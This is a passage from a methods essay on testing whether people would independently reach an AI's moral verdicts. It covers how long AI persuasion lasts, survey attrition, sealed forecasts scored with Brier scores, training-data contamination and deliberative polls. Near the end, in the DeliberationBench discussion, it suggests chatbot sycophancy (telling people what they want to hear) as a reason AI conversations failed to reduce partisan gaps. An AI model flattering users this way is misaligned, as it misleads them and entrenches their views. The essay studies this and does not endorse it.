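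In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, which alerts readers to problems while the editors evaluate them. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The three researchers say that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. In September 2026 they released corrected data for 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The immediate effect looks secure, but the two-month result has less support because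 it comes from only one of the original experiments.

AI persuasion about politics seems to fade much more. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with AI. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Even less remained for the same model's voice version, whose effect on which party people said they would prefer was 0.8% a week later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

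The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who had compared AI with champion debaters and other human persuaders. In September 2026, a median of 10 months after the conversations, they asked 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, for their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9).

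| Source of persuasion | Delay | Share of immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Op-eds (Coppock and colleagues) | 10 to 30 days | About 50% |
| AI on conspiracy theories (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) | 2 months | About 100% |
| AI on political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*) | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| AI on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
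| People on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The last two rows don't show that AI persuasion lasts better than human persuasion. If the human persuaders had also kept 14% of their effect, their later effect would have been about 1 point, well within its interval. The AI's 14% is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from 3% to 26% based on the interval around the later effect, even if we treat the immediate effect as exact.

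If persuasion faded at a constant rate, researchers could calculate its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its effect:

half-life = delay × ln 2 / ln(1 / persistence ratio)

A ratio of 0.4 after one month gives a half-life of about 23 days. At that rate, only about 0.01% of the effect would remain after 10 months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%, which implies a half-life of about three and a half months. The experiments used different models and conversations, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Still, the op-eds also lost much of their effect early and little afterwards. One follow-up can't show whether the invented 9 points are still disappearing or have settled, so researchers need at least two.

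An average ratio can also hide large differences between questions. In eight experiments on fact-checks during the 2020 US election, researchers first reported that 66% of the effect on people's factual beliefs remained after a week, and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 48.9% and 34.3%, and the second is no longer distinguishable from zero. Of the six claims followed for more than two weeks, fact-checks still had a detectable effect on beliefs about only one, and that effect had barely faded. A moral study that averages over several dilemmas could produce an equally misleading ratio.

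### When people forget the source

Influence can also grow over time, as in the sleeper effect. People first discount a message because of something that came with it, such as a warning about its source. Later they remember the message but no longer connect it with the warning. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on warnings attached to fake news, explains the effect this way. But *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes a long history of failures to obtain or replicate it.

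The timing of the warning may matter. According to *The continued influence effect and situation models*, people who know a message's source from the start should consider it as they interpret the message. People who learn the source afterwards should store it separately from the message, so it may affect their answers at first but not after a delay. A moral study would therefore be more likely to produce a sleeper effect if it revealed the AI's authorship only after people had read the argument.

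An AI label can act as such a warning. In the invented example, 70% of people endorsed the verdict when the AI's argument carried an AI label, and 72% when it carried a human label. Suppose both figures are 66% six weeks later. The label no longer makes a difference, but the argument lost influence under both labels. This isn't a sleeper effect in the strict sense, which would require the AI-labelled argument to gain influence compared with the control group. If forgetting the label could add only 2 points, a study with 1,000 people in each arm would probably fail to detect that increase.

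The reverse could happen when a trusted source gives weak arguments. People might notice at first that the arguments are poor, then forget this and remember only that someone credible supported the verdict. Agreement would then grow because of deference, so researchers can't assume that a late rise means people have come to appreciate the reasons.

### What can go wrong between the two surveys

People who leave a study may differ from those who return. Suppose 660 of the 1,000 people in the invented AI arm endorse the verdict six weeks later. If 80% of these people return but only 60% of the others do, the researchers will hear from 528 who endorse it and 204 who don't, so endorsement will appear to be 72%. If 73% of the control group returns regardless of opinion, its measured endorsement will still be 57%. The later effect will look like 15 points instead of 9, and it will seem not to have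 faded.

About 73% of people return in both arms, so comparing the return rates wouldn't reveal the problem. Coppock and colleagues found no significant difference between arms in the share of people who answered their later surveys, with 84% returning after 10 days and 69% after 30. This is reassuring, but it can't show that the same kinds of people left each arm. Researchers should also recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who returned. Hackenburg and colleagues did this and found an effect of 12.9 points, about the same as in the full sample.

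Researchers can also calculate how much the missing participants could change the result. Suppose 70% of each arm returns, and the verdict is endorsed by 66% of those returning in the AI arm and 57% in the control group. If everyone missing from the AI arm rejected it and everyone missing from the control group endorsed it, the later effect would be −24 points. The opposite assumption gives +36. With 95% returning, the range narrows to between 4 and 14 points, so paying people well to come back may be worth more than recruiting a larger sample. Researchers can also give extra weight to returning participants who resemble those who left, but only on characteristics they have measured. The AI's advantage over human persuaders held when Hackenburg and colleagues used both reweighting and bounds, though their bounds dealt specifically with differences in dropout between arms.

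Participants may also consult an AI between the surveys. Suppose 20% of people in both arms ask a chatbot about the promise, and that afterwards their original arm no longer affects what they think. The later effect would shrink from 9 points to 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the persistence ratio from 0.6 to 0.48. The later effect could also be overestimated if the experiment made people in the AI arm curious enough to ask a chatbot for more arguments, because the follow-up would then include the effect of a second conversation.

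Some respondents may remember their first answer and repeat it. Coppock and colleagues gave a random half of respondents a distraction task in the 10-day survey, partly to guard against this. Researchers can test for it with a version of the Solomon design that omits the immediate question for a random half of each arm. If the later effect is 9 points among people who answered both times but 6 among those who answered only later, some of the persistence may come from people sticking to their first answer. But a gap that small would be hard to tell from chance.

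A short interval makes it harder to rule out memory and momentary compliance as explanations. It can also measure an effect before most of the fading has happened, as a survey the day after the op-eds might have done. A very long interval increases dropout and outside influence. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattentive answers or attempts to please the researchers. Their argument is much more convincing after 10 months than after two days, when people may still remember what they thought the study was about.

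### Asking a harder question the second time

Researchers can learn more from a follow-up if they also change the question, because a new case shows whether people can apply the principle they heard. Instead of the laptop, researchers could describe a promise to give a neighbour a bicycle, then a second such promise that the neighbour obtained by lying about being ill. People who understood the argument about trust have a reason to judge the second promise differently, while those who remember only "keep your promises" may judge the two alike. But passing this test doesn't rule out deference, as the case of Howell's ethicist Sam shows.

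Real events can supply new cases too. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The results suggested that one conversation with an AI could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. An event that happens after the conversation makes a good test, because the AI can't have told participants what to think about it.

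Another option is to show a new counterargument to a random half of each arm at the follow-up. Suppose the AI's effect at that point is 9 points among people who don't read the counterargument and 3 points among those who do. Then most of the remaining influence depended on people not having seen that objection. If the effect is 9 points in both groups, people might have understood the reasons well enough to answer the objection, or they might just have become attached to their view.

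A more direct test of deference is to tell people that a computer chose the AI's side at random, then ask them again. This works only if the researchers actually assigned the sides at random. Once people know this, they have no reason to treat the AI's verdict as evidence, although its arguments may still be good. The control group should answer again too. If the effect falls from 9 points to 5 when people answer again, those 4 points probably depended on people thinking the AI had chosen its side for a reason.

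The remaining 5 points may not be due to the AI's arguments, because beliefs can outlast the evidence that produced them. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. The researchers gave participants false feedback about how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then explained that the results had been decided in advance and at random. Participants who had been told they did well still tended to think they were good at the task, and those who had been told they failed still tended to think they were bad at it. People who had only watched and overheard the session kept their mistaken impressions too.

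Belief perseverance could have the same effect in a moral study. A woman who accepted the AI's verdict on trust may later have thought of her own reasons for it, such as a time when a friend let her down. She would still have those reasons after learning that the computer chose the verdict at random. On Howell's account, she may no longer be deferring, because her own reasons now sustain the belief. But she might have found equally good reasons for the other verdict if the computer had chosen it.

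The opposite-verdict arm helps here. With a persistence ratio of 0.6, the invented 35-point gap between the two AI arms would shrink to 21 points after six weeks. If the gap were still 12 points after the announcement, at least 12% of people's answers would depend on the computer's random choice, even though they knew about it.

Ross and his co-authors also tried a fuller debriefing, in which they explained how impressions persist after people learn that the evidence was false. This generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. A moral study could randomly give half the participants the ordinary explanation and half the fuller one. If the AI's effect is 5 points after the ordinary explanation and 2 after the fuller one, perseverance may account for the 3-point difference. But the fuller explanation makes it obvious that the researchers expect people to reconsider, so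 some of the drop could be a demand effect.

Researchers can't debrief participants until they have measured the lasting effect, so some participants will spend weeks with a view that random assignment helped to produce. In the GPT-4o voice study, OpenAI waited until people had completed the one-week survey, then debriefed them and played audio clips supporting the opposing side.

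## Registering forecasts of what people will come to endorse

If people would eventually reach an AI's verdict by themselves, opinion should move towards it even among those who have never encountered the AI's view. Researchers can test this with a forecast, by recording now what they expect people to endorse in several years and later checking whether they do. Following up participants whom the AI persuaded can't test it, because they have already encountered its view.

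### Writing and sealing a forecast

Researchers first fix the AI's verdicts, as they would for an experiment. For each verdict, they then state the probability that a majority of a named population will endorse it by a set date. They can also ask the AI for this probability, as long as they ask it separately from the moral question. For example, a forecast might give a 5% chance that more than half of British adults will say in October 2036 that it is wrong to eat animals. The 5% is the chance of a majority, not the share of adults who will agree, which might be 20%. Researchers also have to specify the survey question, the sampling method and the treatment of "don't know" answers, because any of these could push a close result across 50%.

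To seal the forecasts, researchers save them in a file and publish only the date and the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character produces a completely different code, so when the researchers release the file years later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has edited the file. But a short file is easy to guess. Three forecasts in steps of ten percentage points have only 1,331 possible combinations, so a reader could try them all until the codes matched. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the hash prevents this.

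Researchers should also announce how many files they have sealed and promise to open all of them. Otherwise, they could seal a hundred contradictory forecasts and open only the most accurate one.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Researchers keep the forecasts from participants because a published forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose an AI forecasts that a majority will endorse a verdict in 2031, but only 48% of people would do so if nobody heard the forecast. If hearing it persuades another 3% to join the expected majority, 51% endorse the verdict, and the forecast comes true only because it was published. Publishing a forecast might have this effect just by drawing attention to the question. Pontus Strimling, who studies how moral opinions change, told Nautilus that good arguments move public opinion only if people are discussing the question. A forecast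 can also prevent the outcome it predicts if it alarms opponents into campaigning harder.

Sealing an AI's forecast doesn't stop the AI from expressing the same moral view to its users every day. If those conversations create the majority it predicted, the forecast shows only that the AI is persuasive. Researchers therefore have to measure the outcome in people who haven't encountered the AI's view, and such people become harder to find each year as the view spreads.

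The effect of publication is easier to measure. Researchers can tell a random half of a survey sample about the forecast and ask everyone the moral question on the set date. If 52% of the informed half endorse the verdict and 47% of the others do, publication added 5 points, and researchers should score the forecast against the 47%.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

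Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to verdict i, and oᵢ is 1 if a majority endorsed that verdict and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible score is 1. Suppose an AI gives three verdicts probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and people come to endorse the first two but not the third. In this invented case, the score is

[(0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.097

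Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever happens.

The Brier score gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster really believes that the probability is q but reports p, the score they should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so honesty is the best strategy.

Three forecasts are far too few to show skill. Even if 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 were exactly the right probabilities, the expected score would be 0.203, so the AI in the example was lucky to get 0.097. If each verdict were equally likely to go either way, the same three outcomes would occur one time in eight.

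### Simple forecasts the AI should beat

Giving every forecast a probability of 0.5 is a poor baseline, because anyone who reads opinion polls can do better. The fairest baselines use only information that was public when the researchers sealed the forecast file.

One rival forecast is that present opinion won't change. Researchers turn this into a probability by looking up how often questions with similar support have crossed 50% over the same number of years.

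Another forecast extends the existing trend. A straight line would eventually predict support above 100%, so forecasters usually work with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who agree to people who don't. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 a year, ten years will raise support from 30% to 41%, or from 50% to 62%.

The gap between younger and older people provides a third forecast. Suppose 45% of adults endorse a verdict now, including 65% of the youngest and 25% of the oldest. If newcomers replace 15% of the adult population over ten years, and nobody else changes their mind, the forecast is

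45 + 0.15 × (65 − 25) = 51%

This assumes that tomorrow's young adults will resemble today's, and that people keep their views as they age. It fails if people adopt a view when they have children or retire, and it misses any change that affects all ages at once.

In the invented example, the forecasts might compare like this:

| Forecast | First verdict (endorsed) | Second verdict (endorsed) | Third verdict (not endorsed) | Brier score |
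|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Present opinion | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.170 |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.097 |
| Age gap | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.087 |
| Trend | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.060 |

The AI looks impressive beside the first two rows, but here anyone with a few old surveys could have beaten it.

### Predicting change by counting arguments

Moral argument theory is a more demanding rival. According to the theory, nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity mostly persuade conservatives. When people argue, the side with more of the widely accepted arguments should therefore win more converts, and opinion should slowly move toward its position.

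Researchers measure this by asking people a moral question, then having them tick which arguments on a list support their own answer and which support the opposite one. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, they subtract the share of people who ticked it for one side from the share who ticked it for the other. The average of these differences is the argument advantage, which runs from −1 to 1. If 60% think that fairness supports an answer and 20% think it supports the opposite, fairness contributes 0.4. Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) found in *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* that opponents and supporters of an opinion give similar ratings, as do people in different countries.

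In 2019, Strimling and three colleagues tested an early version of the theory on opinion data covering 74 issues and more than 40 years. Stockholm University reports that opinions with stronger links to fairness and harm arguments gained support, and that those with the strongest links gained it fastest. This could explain why support for gay rights rose quickly while views on euthanasia, where both sides have powerful arguments, changed more slowly.

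The data already existed, however, so this wasn't a forecast. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, came closer to the sealed design. They used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about moral issues for decades, and first checked how well their method would have predicted opinion in 2018 from data up to 2010. Across 63 issues, the mean squared error was 19.9 for predictions based on argument advantage (a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points), 27.8 for those based on trends (about 5.3 points) and 44.9 for those that assumed no change (about 6.7 points).

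Nobody could have made the first of those forecasts in 2010, though, because the researchers collected the argument ratings years later. Watching same-sex marriage win on grounds of fairness may make someone more likely to tick "fairness", so the ratings might partly reflect the change they were supposed to predict.

The researchers then registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey's results came out. The pandemic had delayed that survey until 2021, and it included 60 of the opinions. This time the squared error was 29.7 for both argument advantage and trends, and 32.7 for no change. Argument advantage passed the researchers' preregistered test by beating the no-change forecast, but it reduced the typical error only from 5.7 points to 5.4. It predicted the direction of change for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for trends and an expected 50% for random guessing.

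The survey's results were hard to forecast that year because it had moved from in-person interviews to the web, and its response rate had dropped from 60% to 17%. The police killing of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol had also changed opinion on related questions. When the researchers left out 14 such questions, forecasts based on argument advantage had an error of 15.7, compared with 18.3 for forecasts based on trends and 21.3 for forecasts of no change. They hadn't planned this analysis, and after any forecast it would be easy to find reasons to exclude the worst misses. Still, the accuracy of a sealed forecast over a few years clearly depends on events that no theory of moral argument could predict.

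Tests outside the United States have also supported the theory. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) compared argument ratings from Americans and Greeks with existing survey data from 94 societies. In the preregistered analysis, argument advantage correlated with the rate of change at 0.87 on ten issues from one set of surveys and at 0.54 on 15 issues from another. By a count from the paper's table, 17 of those 25 issues (again 68%) moved in the predicted direction, and opinion had barely moved on most of the others. The clearest miss was equal rights for legal immigrants, which had one of the largest argument advantages but seems to have lost support. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising immigration created practical concerns that moral arguments don't capture. *Testing Moral Argument Theory in a Developing Country* (Souza, 2020)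 found that argument advantage also predicted the direction and speed of change in Brazil.

Some experimental evidence also supports the mechanism. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative.

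### Why unpopular verdicts are the best test

The success of argument advantage makes it hard to treat accurate forecasts as a sign of moral insight, because the method just counts ticks on a questionnaire. An AI could likewise predict opinion well because it has learned how people argue, without being any better at telling right from wrong. A correct forecast also doesn't show that the opinion it predicted is right.

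Popular verdicts make the test even weaker, since an AI can repeat what most people think and then correctly predict that they will go on thinking it. The test should therefore concentrate on verdicts that most people now reject. This also changes the score that counts as good. Suppose, in another invented example, that researchers follow 40 unpopular verdicts and six of them win a majority by the set date. A forecaster who knew only that about 15% of such verdicts succeed could say 0.15 every time and score

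0.15 × 0.85² + 0.85 × 0.15² = 0.1275

An AI that scored 0.11 would be far below 0.25 but only slightly better than this rival. Researchers can express its advantage as a skill score:

skill = 1 − AI's score / rival's score = 1 − 0.11 / 0.1275 = 0.14

The AI's error was therefore 14% lower than the rival's. With only six successes, one unexpected result could erase that lead. Answers to related questions also tend to change together, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of questions. For instance, the 60 opinions in the 2021 test covered only 21 themes.

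A yes-or-no outcome also loses information, because a rise from 20% to 49% counts as a failure. Forecasting the percentage itself, as Strimling and colleagues did, gets more information from a small set of questions.

Researchers can also test the AI's verdicts separately from its skill at forecasting. They choose questions with minorities of similar size, then compare how opinion changes when the AI sides with the minority and when it sides with the majority. If the minority view gains 6 points over five years when the AI supports it and 1 point when the AI opposes it, the verdicts help predict where opinion is heading. But the AI may have learned its minority views from young people who write a lot online and whose opinions were going to spread anyway. Researchers should therefore match the questions on present support, its trend, and how much it differs between age groups. A difference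 that remains after this matching would show that the AI's verdicts anticipated the change in opinion, but not that the change was in the right direction.

### Predicting considered answers from quick ones

Some forecasts can be checked quickly. In the invented example used throughout these designs, 40% of people endorse the verdict at first and 55% do after reflection without AI. Researchers could seal a forecast of the second figure and check it within weeks, or forecast what a panel will conclude. The obvious rival forecast is that people's answers after reflection will match their quick ones, which in this example would wrongly predict that most people will reject the verdict.

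Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, studied how well computer programs could predict slow judgments from quick ones. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two kinds of factual question. In one task, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They answered after 15 seconds and could revise their estimate over the next four minutes. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true. They had up to eight minutes in total and could search the web.

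The programs predicted the probability each person would give at the end. On the estimation questions, the best program had a mean squared error of 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50%. When the researchers hid about 97% of the slow judgments during training, the lowest error was 0.112, so quick answers could replace many of the slow ones. The gains were much smaller on political statements, where the best program had an error of 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

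Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their data had serious limitations. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Of the programs trained on all the data, the one with the lowest errors relied on other people's answers to the same question, without using the question's wording or the person's identity, so it couldn't have predicted answers to a question that nobody had answered yet.

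This approach might work better for moral questions if reflection changes more answers, or worse if people's considered views differ for reasons their quick answers don't reveal. A moral version would need questions hard enough that a week's thought could change people's answers, and participants who do their thinking without a chatbot.

### When the training data contain the answer

An AI can appear to predict moral change because its training text already describes that change. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *ProgressGym* how hard this is to avoid. To study whether an AI could learn how moral views develop and anticipate the next step, they trained language models to stand in for the people of each century, using 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022.

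In the prediction task, an AI learns the preferences of one century after another and scores points for holding values close to those of later centuries. A questionnaire converts each model's values into 19 numbers for comparison. Some versions learn only the current century's preferences, while others project past changes into the future.

Extrapolation helped with one method of training the AI, raising the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. It didn't help with the other method, where learning only the current century's preferences produced the highest score overall, 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their century models may not reflect historical values very well. The scoring also rewards closeness to later values, whether or not those values were better.

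Another weakness is that even the 17th-century model may contain traces of later moral views. The researchers built all the models by training Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, on historical text, and Llama 3's original training had probably covered events such as the abolition of slavery. A cleaner test would train each model from scratch on texts from before its cut-off date, although far less text survives from the earliest centuries.

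The same doubt applies to any experiment in which a language model "predicts" a survey that is already public. The 2021 American results and Strimling and colleagues' forecasts up to 2030 are both online, so a recent model could repeat either without understanding moral change. Telling it to ignore everything after 2018 isn't enough, because researchers can't check whether it has done so.

Researchers can look for signs that a model is remembering survey results by comparing its errors on surveys published before and after its training data end. Suppose the model's squared error is 12 on the earlier surveys and 29 on the later ones, while the no-change forecast has errors of 33 and 31. The model's advantage drops from 64% to 6%, which suggests that it was mostly remembering the earlier results. The no-change forecast matters because some years are harder to predict than others.

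The most reliable solution is to seal the forecasts before anyone collects the answers. Researchers should record the model's version and the date its training data end, and turn off its web search so it can't look up early results. They should also save any polls they give it, so that rival forecasts can use the same information.

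## Panels that deliberate without AI

To check a forecast of what people will think after reflection, researchers need people who have reflected. Members of an ordinary control group often answer alone, know few of the relevant facts and hear from nobody who disagrees. An unaided panel gives people time, information and opposing views, but no AI. Its final judgments are an estimate of what the wider population would conclude under the same conditions.

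The best-developed version is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. These polls usually deal with public policy, but researchers could use the same method for moral questions.

### From random invitation to private ballot

Researchers first seal the AI's verdict, then invite a random sample of the population. They pay for travel, childcare and lost wages so that the panel doesn't consist mainly of retired people and political enthusiasts. Everyone who accepts answers the moral question in private, which gives the baseline. A computer then randomly assigns them to deliberate or to join a control group that only answers the surveys. This assignment should come after people have accepted, because those willing to give up a weekend to discuss ethics may differ from those who refuse.

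People write the briefing without help from AI. For the laptop dilemma, someone who would keep the promise and someone who would take the higher price could each write the case for their side, then check the other's factual claims. Participants read both cases and discuss the question in small, randomly formed groups. A moderator keeps the conversation going without giving an opinion. The groups also question experts who disagree with one another.

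At the end, everyone on the panel answers the original question again in private, and the control group answers it on the same day. The researchers open the file containing the AI's verdict only after that, because moderators who knew the verdict might have encouraged some arguments more than others.

Suppose that in the invented example, 600 people deliberate and another 600 form the control group. Endorsement of the AI's verdict starts at 40% in both groups and rises to 55% on the panel and 42% in the control group, so deliberation adds 13 of the panel's 15 points. The other two would have come anyway, perhaps from the news or from answering the same question twice. The panel goes from mostly rejecting the verdict to mostly accepting it without hearing the AI's case, as we would expect from independent convergence.

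### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 Americans travelled to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in a deliberative poll called America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that they read balanced materials vetted by bipartisan experts, talked in moderated small groups and questioned panels of competing experts.

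In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues compared the participants with a control group that answered the same questions but did not attend. Before the event, Democrats and Republicans were strongly polarized on 26 of about 49 proposals. Afterward, they were closer on 22 of the 26, and 19 of these shifts were statistically significant.

A control group helps rule out that week's news as the reason people changed their minds, but it can't show whether the reason was the briefing, the experts or being among strangers. Researchers who only want to know what people think after deliberating don't need to settle that, but they can't then claim that the arguments were responsible.

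Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how they intended to vote (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*). Changes in people's opinions on the issues seem to have lasted less well. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the event, says people ultimately went back to their old views. If members of a moral panel did too, the judgments they made while the facts were fresh would seem the better estimate of their considered opinion. But they might also have gone back because they had agreed with their group partly to be sociable.

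### When talking to an AI resembles deliberating

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI change opinions in the same way as deliberative polls. It used 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three were America in One Room events, which supplied proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, was about how chatbots should behave.

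For *DeliberationBench*, researchers recruited 4,088 Americans on Prolific and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated their support for the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10. About three-quarters discussed the topic with their model, for ten minutes on average, while the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. No model was told to persuade. According to the paper's supplement, the discussion group's models were told only to keep their name and maker secret, and the control group's models were told to stick to travel.

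For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two changes tended to go in the same direction for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). They detected no association in the travel group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

If every proposal counts as an independent observation, p-values of 0.02 and 0.01 correspond to correlations of roughly 0.4, so the poll results would account for less than a fifth of the variation in the AI's effects. These estimates are rough because opinions on related proposals tend to move together. Hewitt and colleagues also note that noise in both datasets makes the association look weaker than it is.

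They attribute the match to discussing the topic rather than to chatting with an AI or thinking about the issue alone. This is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a modest association would have been harder to detect. Directly testing the difference between the two associations would provide stronger evidence.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, with no significant difference overall, even though participants liked some much more than others and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures.

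The AI conversations did not resemble deliberation in their effect on disagreement. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but hardly changed after the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). The spread of opinion also fell in the polls and rose after the AI conversations, although the rise wasn't significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a chatbot may be more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell people what they want to hear.

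Hewitt and colleagues defend deliberation as a standard mainly on the basis of its procedure. People who disagree about which way opinion should move can still agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to move it. Participants also learn facts and hear from opponents, and Hewitt and colleagues believe that people who change their minds do so primarily because they recognise reasons they endorse. They concede that experts have to choose what goes into the briefing, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that polls go out of date. An AI could do better than a panel by supplying a fact the panel missed, so they don't recommend training models to match the polls.

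Everyone in the discussion group had talked to a chatbot, so their answers estimate Y(1), what people think after contact with AI, rather than Y(0), what they would think without it. In the invented example, an unaided panel moves from 40% to 55% and readers of the AI's argument move from 40% to 70%. Both groups move in the same direction, but the readers move 15 points further. The models may also have learned the polls' published results in training. A loose correlation across 65 proposals can't show that people would reach any particular verdict by themselves.

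For a test of independent convergence, the most valuable part of the comparison is the polls from 2019 and 2021, which predate ChatGPT.

### Group verdicts and private judgments

A panel's members may go along with the group without being convinced. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022), in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one*, had groups of four or five people judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. According to the paper's highlights, as quoted in a 2021 Marginal Revolution blog post of the same title, the groups' agreed verdicts were more utilitarian than their members' private judgments, which the discussion did not change. Researchers who recorded only the group's answer would therefore have mistaken a public compromise for a change of mind.

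Private final ballots solve this problem only if people stop conforming once the discussion ends. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies in which participants judged privately, then as a group, then privately again. He found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Groups instead compromised, rating both options as more acceptable and less morally required. They also moved towards the view that most members already held, and this time their later private judgments changed too. A private ballot can't show whether that change came from good arguments or from being outnumbered.

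It helps to test a verdict that most people reject at first. If every group of 12 in the invented panel adopted its initial majority view, with tied groups equally likely to go either way, endorsement would fall from 40% to about 25%. This is because most randomly formed groups would start with a majority against the verdict. A rise to 55% is therefore hard to explain through this kind of conformity. If most people had endorsed the verdict from the start, conformity alone could have produced a rise.

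The evidence doesn't show that groups generally become more utilitarian, so researchers can't apply a standard correction for such a shift. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* found groups more sensitive to consequences than individuals and no less sensitive to moral norms. In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, adults chose the utilitarian option less often in groups. Adolescents changed little overall, mainly because about as many switched toward the utilitarian option as away from it.

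Group discussion also reduced utilitarian answers in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, where 119 people judged dilemmas. The share of utilitarian judgments fell from 52.9% by intuition to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after group discussion, so more than half of the drop came before any discussion. A moral panel could separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking alone by adding a third arm, whose members read the same briefing and think about it alone for the same length of time.

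### Speakers, organisers and volunteers

A confident speaker can pull a group towards their own view. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) studied this using data from 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Each person rated how acceptable they found controversial actions, such as an abortion after 20 weeks, on a scale from 0 to 10, and said how sure they were. Groups of three then had two minutes per case to agree on a number, or write an X if they couldn't.

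Groups agreed more often if the person in the middle was confident and the people at the extremes were unsure. The middle person also had the most influence on the group's number, especially when confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be confident, though, so something else about these people, such as tact, might explain their success.

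In Buenos Aires, participants then rated the cases again in private. The group's average became more extreme in 41.1% of debates and less extreme in 42.5%. The direction of the change could depend on who happened to sit together. If three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average is 6.3. If the group then moves toward the middle person's rating of 9, its average becomes more extreme.

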